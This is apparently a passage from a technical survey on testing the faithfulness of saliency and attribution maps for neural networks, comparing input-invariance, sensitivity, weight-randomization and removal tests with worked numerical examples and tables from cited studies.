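Some changes to the input are large but make no difference to the model. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with pixels coded from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network whose first-layer bias cancels the shift. If the first layer of the original network computes w·x + b and m is the shift, the second network uses the bias b − w·m. Both networks have the same weights, give the same output for every digit, and are 98.3% accurate. The change is like recording temperatures in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius and adjusting the model to match.

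Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should stay the same when a change to the input doesn't affect the model's output, which they call input invariance. The gradient and guided backpropagation met this requirement, but gradient times input and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation did not. Whether SmoothGrad met it depended on the method it averaged. Integrated Gradients met it with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros.

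A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the model is 2·x₁ + x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image (1, 0) gives an output of 2, and gradient times input is (2, 0). After the shift, the same image is (0, −1) and the model is 2·x₁ + x₂ + 3. The output is still 2, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros both give (0, −1). Integrated Gradients still gives (2, 0) if the baseline is black, which is now (−1, −1).

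The obvious reply is that the baseline has to shift too. In the new coding, zero stands for white, so the map (0, −1) compares the image with a white one. That comparison is correct, because the model outputs 3 for a white image and darkening the second pixel lowers the output by 1. If the tester adds the same shift to the input and the baseline, the difference between them doesn't change, so neither does the Integrated Gradients map.

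The same argument applies to a harder test, in which Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and again adjusted the bias to cancel it. Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried because the boxes appeared in its maps. But the black baseline still had no boxes, so they were part of the difference between the input and the baseline. Adding the boxes to the baseline would have removed them from the map.

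A faithful map of slopes must be input invariant, and so must a faithful map of contributions relative to a particular image. A map of contributions relative to fixed pixel values need not be, because those values represent a different image after the input is shifted. Input invariance doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since guided backpropagation and any fixed map are also input invariant.

Zero baselines can still mislead users in practice. Gradient times input has a fixed baseline of zero, and people who leave the baseline at zero in other methods may not know what zero means after someone else has prepared the data. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift that made gradient times input produce a map of their choice.

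### Altered maps with unchanged predictions

An attacker can also look for small changes to the input that alter the map. Yeh and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019), which showed that an altered image can look the same as the original to a person but have a very different saliency map. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of these attacks, in which the attacker searches near the original for an input that the model puts in the same class but whose map is as different as possible.

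When an attack changes a gradient map, the attribution method isn't at fault, because the new map gives the network's exact slopes at the altered image. The attack has found two nearly identical images, with the same label, at which those slopes differ. Any fault lies with the network or with the decision to explain it with slopes. Fault is harder to assign for Integrated Gradients. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, its attributions jump near x₁ = x₂ partly because of the function's slopes and partly because of the method's rule for dividing credit, since Shapley values don't jump there.

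One way to investigate is to change the model and keep the explanation method. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained adversarially, on inputs altered to cause mistakes. They report that the gradient's max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 on the ordinary network to 0.21 on the other. Maps rescaled to length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the first figure is impossible for such maps and the size of the drop is doubtful. SHAP's figures are within that limit and also fell, from 0.35 to 0.23. This fits Tan and Tian's result that the model determines how robust its explanations can be. The gradient's infidelity also fell, from 2.42 to 0.36, but that comparison is less informative. Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so it can fall simply because the new network's output changes less.

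*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) cites work on text by Ju and colleagues, who similarly concluded that a map may change because the model's reasoning has changed. Their conclusion undermines the prediction assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, under which similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations. The function |x| is a counterexample, since its output is the same at −0.01 and 0.01, but increasing x lowers the output at the first point and raises it at the second.

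A fragile map can be a problem even if it is faithful. Suppose a bank tells an applicant which features led to a refusal, and the list changes completely when the recorded age changes by one day. Both lists may be correct, but neither gives the applicant useful advice. The bank would do better to fix the model than to smooth the explanation.

### Comparing the map's change with the model's

If the right amount of change depends on the model, a test could compare the change in the map with the change in the model's behavior. Ideally it would use D, but testers rarely know D for a large network. Three recent proposals use the model's output instead. This is a poor substitute when the map shows slopes, because the slope can change between two inputs that give the same output, as it does for |x| at −1 and 1. In the investment model, the output changes even though the slopes are constant.

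**Adversarial sensitivity.** Manna and Sett look for small changes to a text that do alter the predicted class. They argue that the model's reasoning must then have changed, so a faithful map should change as well. They measure the change as

d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2,

where τ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can compare texts with different words. The distance is 0 if the two maps rank the words in the same order, 1/2 if the rankings are unrelated, and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. Higher is better, the opposite of max-sensitivity. Manna and Sett offer this as a necessary test of faithfulness but not a sufficient one.

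They used three attacks. One replaces words with similar words, another alters letters, and the last changes details such as names, places and numbers. They kept an altered text only if the model gave its new class a probability of at least 70%. These are the average distances for BERT, with the two gradient methods both with and without multiplication by the input:

| Method | Film reviews, words | Film reviews, letters | Film reviews, names and numbers | News topics, words |
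|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The attack on names and numbers rarely succeeded, so its column rests on fewer texts.

Many of these distances are well above 1/2, which means that the second map tends to reverse the first. This is probably because the maps explain the predicted class, which the attack changes. Suppose a linear model adds up the scores of three words, 3, 1 and −3.5, and classifies a review as positive if the total is above zero. Replacing the first word with one that scores 2 changes the total from 0.5 to −0.5. The map for "positive" was (3, 1, −3.5), and the map for "negative" is (−2, −1, 3.5). The ranking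 is exactly reversed, so d is 1, although the model treats the words almost as before. If both maps had explained "positive", d would have been 0.

The same example shows that maps can be accurate without passing the test. A map that gives only the size of each word's effect changes from (3, 1, 3.5) to (2, 1, 3.5). Both maps are accurate, but they rank the words in the same order, so d is 0. If the gradient scores in the experiment also lacked signs, that would help explain why they changed so little.

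An unfaithful map can also get a good result. Random scores have an expected distance of 1/2, which is higher than the gradient's in every experiment Manna and Sett report and about the same as that of Integrated Gradients, which ranges from 0.50 to 0.58. A method that ranked words by their position, from first to last for one class and from last to first for the other, would score close to 1 on film reviews without using the words' meanings.

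**Sensitivity consistency.** Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), compares which parts of an image affect the prediction with which parts affect the map:

1. Divide the image into regions of about 50 pixels and hide random sets of them, 5,000 times.
2. Each time, record how much the model's confidence changes and how well the new map correlates with the original one.
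3. For each region, add up these results over the runs in which it was visible. This gives one ranking of the regions by their effect on the prediction and another by their effect on the map.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means that the same regions matter to both, and random maps average about zero. On MNIST, nearly all the methods averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT did best with 0.351, Grad-CAM scored 0.052, and layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012. When Tan masked groups of weights instead of image regions, the scores were lower, with a maximum of 0.32 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST.

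In a further study on ImageNet, 21 people rated the maps. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did well on both these ratings and the new measure, although people's ratings measure a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

A method can score high even if its maps are unfaithful, because the test measures only how much the maps change. Suppose a method computes a correct map and then moves each attribution to a different pixel, in the same way every time. The correlation between any two of its maps stays the same, so the scrambled method gets the same result as the correct one.

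Faithful maps can also score badly. For the model 10·x₁ + x₂, the gradient map is (10, 1) whichever feature the tester hides. Because hiding either feature leaves the map unchanged, the test has nothing to correlate with the features' effects on the prediction, apart from chance differences in how often each is visible. Tan also acknowledges that masking, like the deletions in removal tests, produces unfamiliar images.

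**Output similarity-based robustness.** Kiourti and colleagues return to the idea that a map should stay the same, but only for inputs that the model treats alike. Their measure is the average distance between the original map and the maps of nearby inputs that have the same predicted class and a logit for that class within δ of the original's, so lower is better. They object that ordinary noise leads to comparisons with inputs that the model treats differently. In their example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised that to 85%.

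To find suitable inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. One part generates images, another is trained to distinguish them from copies of the original, and an extra loss term controls the logit. As printed, this term rewards a fall in the logit of at least δ, the opposite of what the definition requires, though they report that the generated images stayed within δ. They set δ to 5, which is generous because a difference of 5 changes the odds of the class by a factor of about 148 if the other logits stay the same.

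Kiourti and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on well-trained and poorly trained networks for three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An earlier measure of stability ranked Integrated Gradients last on the better network and fourth on the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, for all three datasets. They take this as evidence that the new measure captures weaknesses of the attribution method and not of the model.

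That is a reasonable aim for a measure of robustness, but it makes the measure less useful for testing faithfulness. A method that returned the same map for every input would rank first on every network, regardless of how well the network was trained. The exact slopes of |x| would score badly near zero, where two inputs with the same output have opposite slopes. In the experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but scored lowest on a removal-based measure of faithfulness, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and scored higher. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness is unavoidable in trained networks. Tan and Tian's proof for SmoothGrad suggests that smoothing, at least, can create one.

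## How sensitivity results compare with removal tests and known answers

The small functions in earlier sections show that a map can pass a sensitivity test without being faithful, or fail one despite being faithful, but they don't show how often this happens with real networks. To find out, researchers have run sensitivity and faithfulness tests on the same attribution methods and compared the results. Most measure faithfulness with a removal test, so their conclusions depend on how well that test measures faithfulness. A few instead train networks so that they already know how the networks compute their outputs.

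### Weight randomization and removal on photographs

Binder and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on ResNet-50 and two other ImageNet classifiers, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They averaged the results over 1,000 images. For the weight test, they used cascading randomization and SSIM. The removal test had three steps:

1. Average the attribution scores within each small square of the image, 8 or 15 pixels wide.
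2. Take the 30 squares with the highest averages.
3. Replace them one after another with the same squares from a blurred copy of the image, and record how far the class probability falls.

The two tests gave nearly opposite results. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on weight randomization, but it beat all three by a wide margin on removal. Several versions of LRP also beat all three by a wide margin on removal, despite poor randomization scores.

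Binder and colleagues attribute the gap to the two weaknesses of weight randomization covered earlier: noise lowers the similarity between maps, and partly random networks keep some of their behaviour. These weaknesses help to explain the randomization scores, but not why guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the later layers, does so well on removal tests.

The blurring may be part of the reason. Blurring a patch of clear sky changes almost nothing, so the class probability can't fall much, even if the network relies on its colour. Blurring fur or feathers changes the image much more. Guided backpropagation maps highlight edges and texture, so a tester who follows them blurs the squares that change most. An edge detector would have the same advantage without using the network at all, so it would be a useful control.

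Averaging within squares also favours smooth maps. If neighbouring pixels in a gradient map score 5 and −4, they mostly cancel before the tester ranks the squares. The gradient's poor result may therefore be due more to the averaging than to the slopes themselves.

A removal test that explains one class per photograph can't detect the main fault of guided backpropagation, which is that it gives nearly the same map for every class. If a photograph contains a single object, a map that finds the object will score well whether or not the map depends on the class.

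Binder and colleagues concede that removal testing is imperfect because it produces partly implausible images and its results depend on what replaces the removed parts. They still prefer it to weight randomization because it tests the trained network that people will use rather than a randomized one. That is a good reason to give removal tests more weight, but the removal ranking could still be wrong.

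### Three criteria for text

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, compared removal with two other criteria on text classifiers. They use the word "sensitivity" in yet another sense, for how easily the prediction changes when someone disturbs the words that a map ranks highest. The tester changes the embeddings of the top-ranked words (the lists of numbers that stand for them in the network), leaves the rest alone, and looks for the smallest change δ that alters the prediction:

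ε = min ‖δ‖ such that the model's prediction for e(x) + δ differs from its prediction for e(x).

Here e(x) is the embedding of the original text. A lower ε is better because it means the prediction is sensitive to the words ranked highest in the map. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that most lowers the class score. They repeat this for the top 10% to 50% of words and combine the results.

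To measure stability, they replace up to four words with synonyms and keep only the texts for which the model's output probability barely changes. Among these, they search for the text that most alters the map's ranking of the words and report the rank correlation with the original, where a higher correlation means a more stable map. Manna and Sett's adversarial sensitivity test instead looks for small changes that do alter the prediction.

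Yin and colleagues applied all three criteria to BERT and to a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions. They used 200 test texts from each of three datasets. These are the results for the BiLSTM on Yelp reviews, where comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top words:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
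|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.780 | 12.394 | 0.849 |
| Occlusion | 0.750 | 11.725 | 0.816 |
| Gradient times input | 0.610 | 11.719 | 0.810 |
| LIME | 0.378 | 12.504 | 0.137 |
| VaPGD | 0.166 | 8.943 | 0.901 |
| Gradient | 0.139 | 9.438 | 0.887 |
| Random scores | 0.035 | 14.242 | −0.242 |

Yin and colleagues designed VaPGD, which runs a short PGD search on the whole text and scores each word by how far its embedding moved. It did best on sensitivity and stability, but only slightly better than random on removal. Integrated Gradients did best on removal and second worst on sensitivity, not counting the random scores.

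Across the eight attribution methods that Yin and colleagues ran on both networks, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and sensitivity is −0.50 on these reviews and 0.26 for BERT on short film reviews. How well the criteria agree therefore depends on the network and the data, though neither figure is precise with so few methods.

Much of this disagreement arises because sensitivity tests measure slopes while removal tests measure contributions, as in the investment example. Suppose a bank accepts the investor if the predicted capital is at least $110,000. The prediction is $115,000, so it has to fall by more than $5,000 to change the decision. Lowering x₂ by just over $500 is enough, but x₁ would have to fall by about $4,760. The sensitivity criterion therefore ranks x₂ first, while removal ranks x₁ first, and both rankings are correct.

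For a linear classifier, the smallest change to a set of features that reaches the decision boundary is the output's distance from its threshold divided by the length of the weight vector for those features. The test therefore favors methods that rank features by the size of their slopes, so the strong results of the gradient and VaPGD are not surprising. VaPGD also has the advantage of using the same kind of search as the test. Yin and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should choose a method according to the notion of faithfulness that fits one's goal.

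The criteria also differ in how they treat words that oppose the prediction. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model classifies a text as positive although it contains the word "hate". Removing "hate" hardly lowers the positive score, so a map gets no credit for selecting it under comprehensiveness. It does get credit under sensitivity, because making the word more negative could flip the prediction.

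A map can therefore be faithful about the size of each effect but not show its direction. In the linear model from earlier, three words contribute 3, 1 and −3.5, for a total of 0.5. A map of sizes correctly ranks the third word first, but removing that word raises the total to 4, so the map would do badly on a removal test. A map with signs ranks the first word first, and removing it lowers the total to −2.5. The gradient and VaPGD scores in the table are lengths, so they have no signs, which probably contributed to their low comprehensiveness.

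Stability is weak evidence about either kind of faithfulness. For BERT on the Yelp reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of any method, 0.511, but a stability of only 0.002. As with weight randomization, part of this instability may come from LIME's random sampling. The search also explains why random scores have negative stability. Two random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the tester reports the most different ranking among many.

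### How far removal tests can be trusted

Harborne, Tomsett and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined removal tests. They found little consistency in how researchers calculate them, and showed that the differences can significantly affect the result. A method's measured faithfulness also varied greatly between images and depended on the image's class, so the ranking of methods was inconsistent from image to image. They concluded that quantitative comparisons based on these tests are flawed. The variation between images is the more serious problem for someone checking a particular map, because a method's good average score doesn't guarantee that the map is right.

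ROAR, the removal test that retrains the network, was an early attempt to deal with unfamiliar inputs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that ROAR showed several attribution methods performing about as well as random rankings. But the retrained model may use different features from the original. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original model uses only the first, so the correct map is (1, 0). If a tester removes the first feature and retrains, the new model can use the second and be just as accurate. The test would then wrongly suggest that the first feature was unimportant to the original model.

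Later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can also distort the results, so a successor called ROAD uses replacements that look more like the training data.

Poolpol and colleagues studied the choice of replacement on breast MRI scans. Their classifier sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and uses a vision transformer to process each slice. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with a fixed value, namely one darker than anything in the test scans ("black"), the lowest value in the scan, or one brighter than anything in the test scans ("white"). The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch at all. The table gives the area under the confidence curve as patches disappear, where lower is better:

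| Map | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout follows a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer and adjusts them with gradients.

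Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, which lead in every column and differ by no more than the margin of error. The gap between real and random maps changes much more. The best map beats random scores by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black patches. These patches probably disturb the classifier so much that their location hardly matters. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 0.57 on 116 test scans, so the exact numbers may not carry over to better models.

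They also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, to compare them fairly with methods that don't explain a particular class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. A third method, Grad-SAM, improved slightly. This suggests that some of the advantage on removal tests comes from being sensitive to the class. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so the loss of class information may not fully explain the worse results.

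Removal tests for language models can also favor maps that keep more words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a "soft" version of sufficiency that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A map gets a higher result when the output stays close to the original, but a map with higher scores keeps more words, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a result of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got only 0.089.

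Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score s to a power α:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. The tester chooses α separately for each map so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the words, and repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, random scores had the worst sufficiency of any method on the same reviews, for both Llama and a second model, Mistral.

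The correction worked less well for soft comprehensiveness, which removes the important words instead of keeping them. On a set of short film-review sentences, random scores beat every attribution method on one of the two models (0.466 against 0.458 for the runner-up) and came second on the other. A test that ranks random scores first can't reliably measure faithfulness on that task, so if a sensitivity test disagrees with it, either test could be wrong.

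### Networks whose reasoning is known

Researchers can avoid removal tests by building the answer into the training data. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generated 64-by-64-pixel images with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They labelled the images by a rule and trained a small convolutional network on them. Under one rule, the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise, so the letter is irrelevant.

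To check that the network had learned the intended rule, Kim and colleagues sorted new images into up to 12 groups, one for each combination of objects, and confirmed that the network was almost perfectly accurate in every group. They could compare images that differed in a single object, so they knew which objects affected the output.

They used seven rules. Two were simple, with only one relevant object, and five were complex. A typical complex rule is "if the small box is present, check for the large box; otherwise, read the letter". For each map, they measured the share of the total attribution that fell on the relevant objects and counted more than half as a success. The results bear little relation to those of the weight-randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*:

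| Method | Weight randomization | Simple rules, on average | Complex rules, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Below half | Below half |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Above half | Large drop |
| Integrated Gradients | Passed only with signs | Above half | Barely above half |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | Below half | Below half |

Many failures do not show in the averages. When an irrelevant object appeared in the image, part of the attribution moved to it, although the network's rule had not changed. Among images with both relevant and irrelevant objects, only a version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group for both simple rules. For the five complex rules, only a version of LRP succeeded in every group, and it did so for just one rule.

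The comparison is partly unfair to the gradient. Turning a black pixel white could create part of a box or a letter, so the network's output may well respond to black pixels. If it does, a correct map of slopes gives those pixels non-zero scores, which this measure counts as mistakes. The result is therefore good evidence that the gradient doesn't pick out the relevant object, but not that its slopes are wrong.

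The measure may also overrate methods that multiply by the input. If an image contains only the large box, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline places all of its attribution on the box, even if the network's weights are random. This improves the method's score here, although the same effect counted against it on MNIST digits. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below half, even for the simple rules.

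One of their comparisons improves on weight randomization, which only tests whether a map can distinguish a trained network from a useless one. In practice, people more often need to distinguish two accurate networks that rely on different features, one of which may be a spurious cue. The comparison covered Integrated Gradients maps of networks trained on different rules, and essentially every object was highlighted in every map. In one row of images, the large box looked like the most important object even for networks whose decisions didn't depend on it. A user who doesn't know the rule couldn't work it out from these maps.

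The gradient and SmoothGrad did better on simple rules when networks were trained to resist adversarial changes, but every method still did worse on complex rules.

Other researchers have planted known cues in more realistic images. As Kim and colleagues describe, Yang and Kim (2019) and Adebayo and colleagues (2020) pasted objects from one photograph onto the background of another, so that they knew whether the network used the object or the background. Zhou and colleagues (2022) altered images in ways that had a known effect on the prediction. In all three studies, the network relied on a single feature or region. Kim and colleagues' results for simple rules roughly match the results of the first two studies, so earlier successes may partly reflect the simplicity of the tasks.

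Yin and colleagues used ordinary sentences as a partial substitute for a known answer. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". The noun "telescope" suggests "saw", whereas "tail" would suggest "cat". They argue that a faithful map should rank this noun highly, and the gradient and VaPGD tended to place it near the top. But a parser could also choose the attachment from the verb alone, so the noun is a less certain answer than the boxes in Kim and colleagues' images.

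### When the verdict depends on the similarity measure

A recent study of medical images shows that even the sensitivity side of the comparison can be ambiguous. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, built a small vision transformer that produces its own map along with each prediction. He compared this built-in map with other methods on seven collections of medical images. In the table, deletion is a removal test in which lower is better, and SaCo is a faithfulness measure designed to separate real maps from random ones, for which higher is better. The last two columns compare maps from before and after randomizing all the weights, and lower values mean more change:

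| Method | Deletion | SaCo | Cosine similarity | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.279 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.861 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.220 | 0.628 | 0.225 |
| Built-in map | 0.339 | 0.207 | 0.963 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.188 | 0.919 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.356 | 0.089 | 0.999 | 0.096 |

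Gradient Attention Rollout did best on both faithfulness measures, but it fails weight randomization completely when judged by cosine similarity. It passes almost perfectly when judged by the overlap of the highest-scoring patches, because that overlap is close to the 10% or so that two unrelated maps would share by chance. The two similarity measures disagree in the same way for RISE, which had the worst faithfulness scores of the six methods.

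Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are never negative. Suppose two maps have the same average score, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 20% of that average. Their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, even though they highlight unrelated patches. If the standard deviation is only 3%, the similarity is above 0.999. A nearly flat map will therefore look insensitive to the weights whatever it highlights.

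Cosine similarity and overlap give nearly opposite rankings of the six methods by how much their maps changed, with a rank correlation of −0.77. Neither ranking matches the one by SaCo, with correlations of 0.03 for cosine similarity and −0.54 for overlap. Six methods are too few to show that sensitivity and faithfulness are unrelated, and the weight test used only 28 images per method. But a tester could reach almost any conclusion by choosing the right measure. Angelakis writes that Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive to the weights on all four of his measures. His figures support this for cosine similarity and for a measure of how far two distributions differ, but not for overlap or rank correlation.

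Stability and faithfulness also do not always go together. When Angelakis added slight noise to the images, occlusion's maps had a cosine similarity of 0.908 with its original maps, the lowest of any method. Occlusion also had the highest SaCo score, 0.602, though it has an advantage on such measures because it works by removing patches. Random scores had a similarity of 1.000, presumably because the program drew the same scores each time.

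### Combining the two tests

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, measures the effect of weight randomization through removal instead of comparing attribution maps directly. His networks plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. For each decision, an attribution method ranks the customers, and the tester changes the data of the top-ranked customer. The flip rate is how often the network then chooses a different stop. Afifi divides the trained network's flip rate by that of a copy with random weights. He treats a ratio near 1 as a failure, because it suggests that the attributions would stay much the same if the trained weights were destroyed.

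The ratio doesn't quite measure whether a map works better on the network it describes, though that is worth testing. If the tester computes a new map for the random copy, a perfect method would find the most influential customer in each network. Both flip rates might then be 60%, giving a ratio of 1, and the method would fail even though both maps were correct. Applying both maps to the trained network would be more informative. A faithful method should produce a higher flip rate with the trained network's own map, unless both networks depend on the same customer.

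The ratio also depends on how easily each network's decision flips. A trained network that scores one option well above the others might flip in 10% of cases, while a random one whose options are nearly tied might flip in 40%. The ratio would then be 0.25 even if both maps were correct. Afifi reports that, with the same three attribution methods, networks designed to process graphs had better ratios than a plain attention network. Part of that difference may come from the networks rather than from the quality of the maps.

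His measure of stability has a similar limitation. It checks whether separately trained networks produce the same explanation, but two networks can make similar decisions in different ways, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

### How much a pass is worth

These comparisons show that the two kinds of score can diverge. How much a single result should change someone's mind depends on how often faithful and unfaithful maps pass, and none of these studies measured those rates. A calculation with invented rates shows why they matter.

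Suppose half of all maps are faithful, and that 95% of faithful maps and 80% of unfaithful maps pass a weight-randomization test. Out of 1,000 maps:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Unfaithful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 maps that pass, 475 are faithful, so passing raises the probability that a map is faithful from 50% to about 54%. Of the 125 that fail, 25 are faithful, so failing lowers that probability from 50% to 20%. Failing is much more informative, but only one map in eight fails.

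A pass raises confidence so little here because most unfaithful maps also pass. If only 20% of unfaithful maps passed, a pass would raise confidence that a map is faithful to about 83%. Passing more faithful maps would help far less. Even if all of them passed, confidence would rise only to about 56% if 80% of unfaithful maps still passed.

Passing the randomization test could be evidence that a map is unfaithful. Noisy maps almost always pass, and a faithful map can fail because randomization left much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If 80% of faithful maps and 90% of unfaithful maps passed, a pass would lower confidence that a map is faithful from 50% to about 47%, and a fail would raise it to about 67%.
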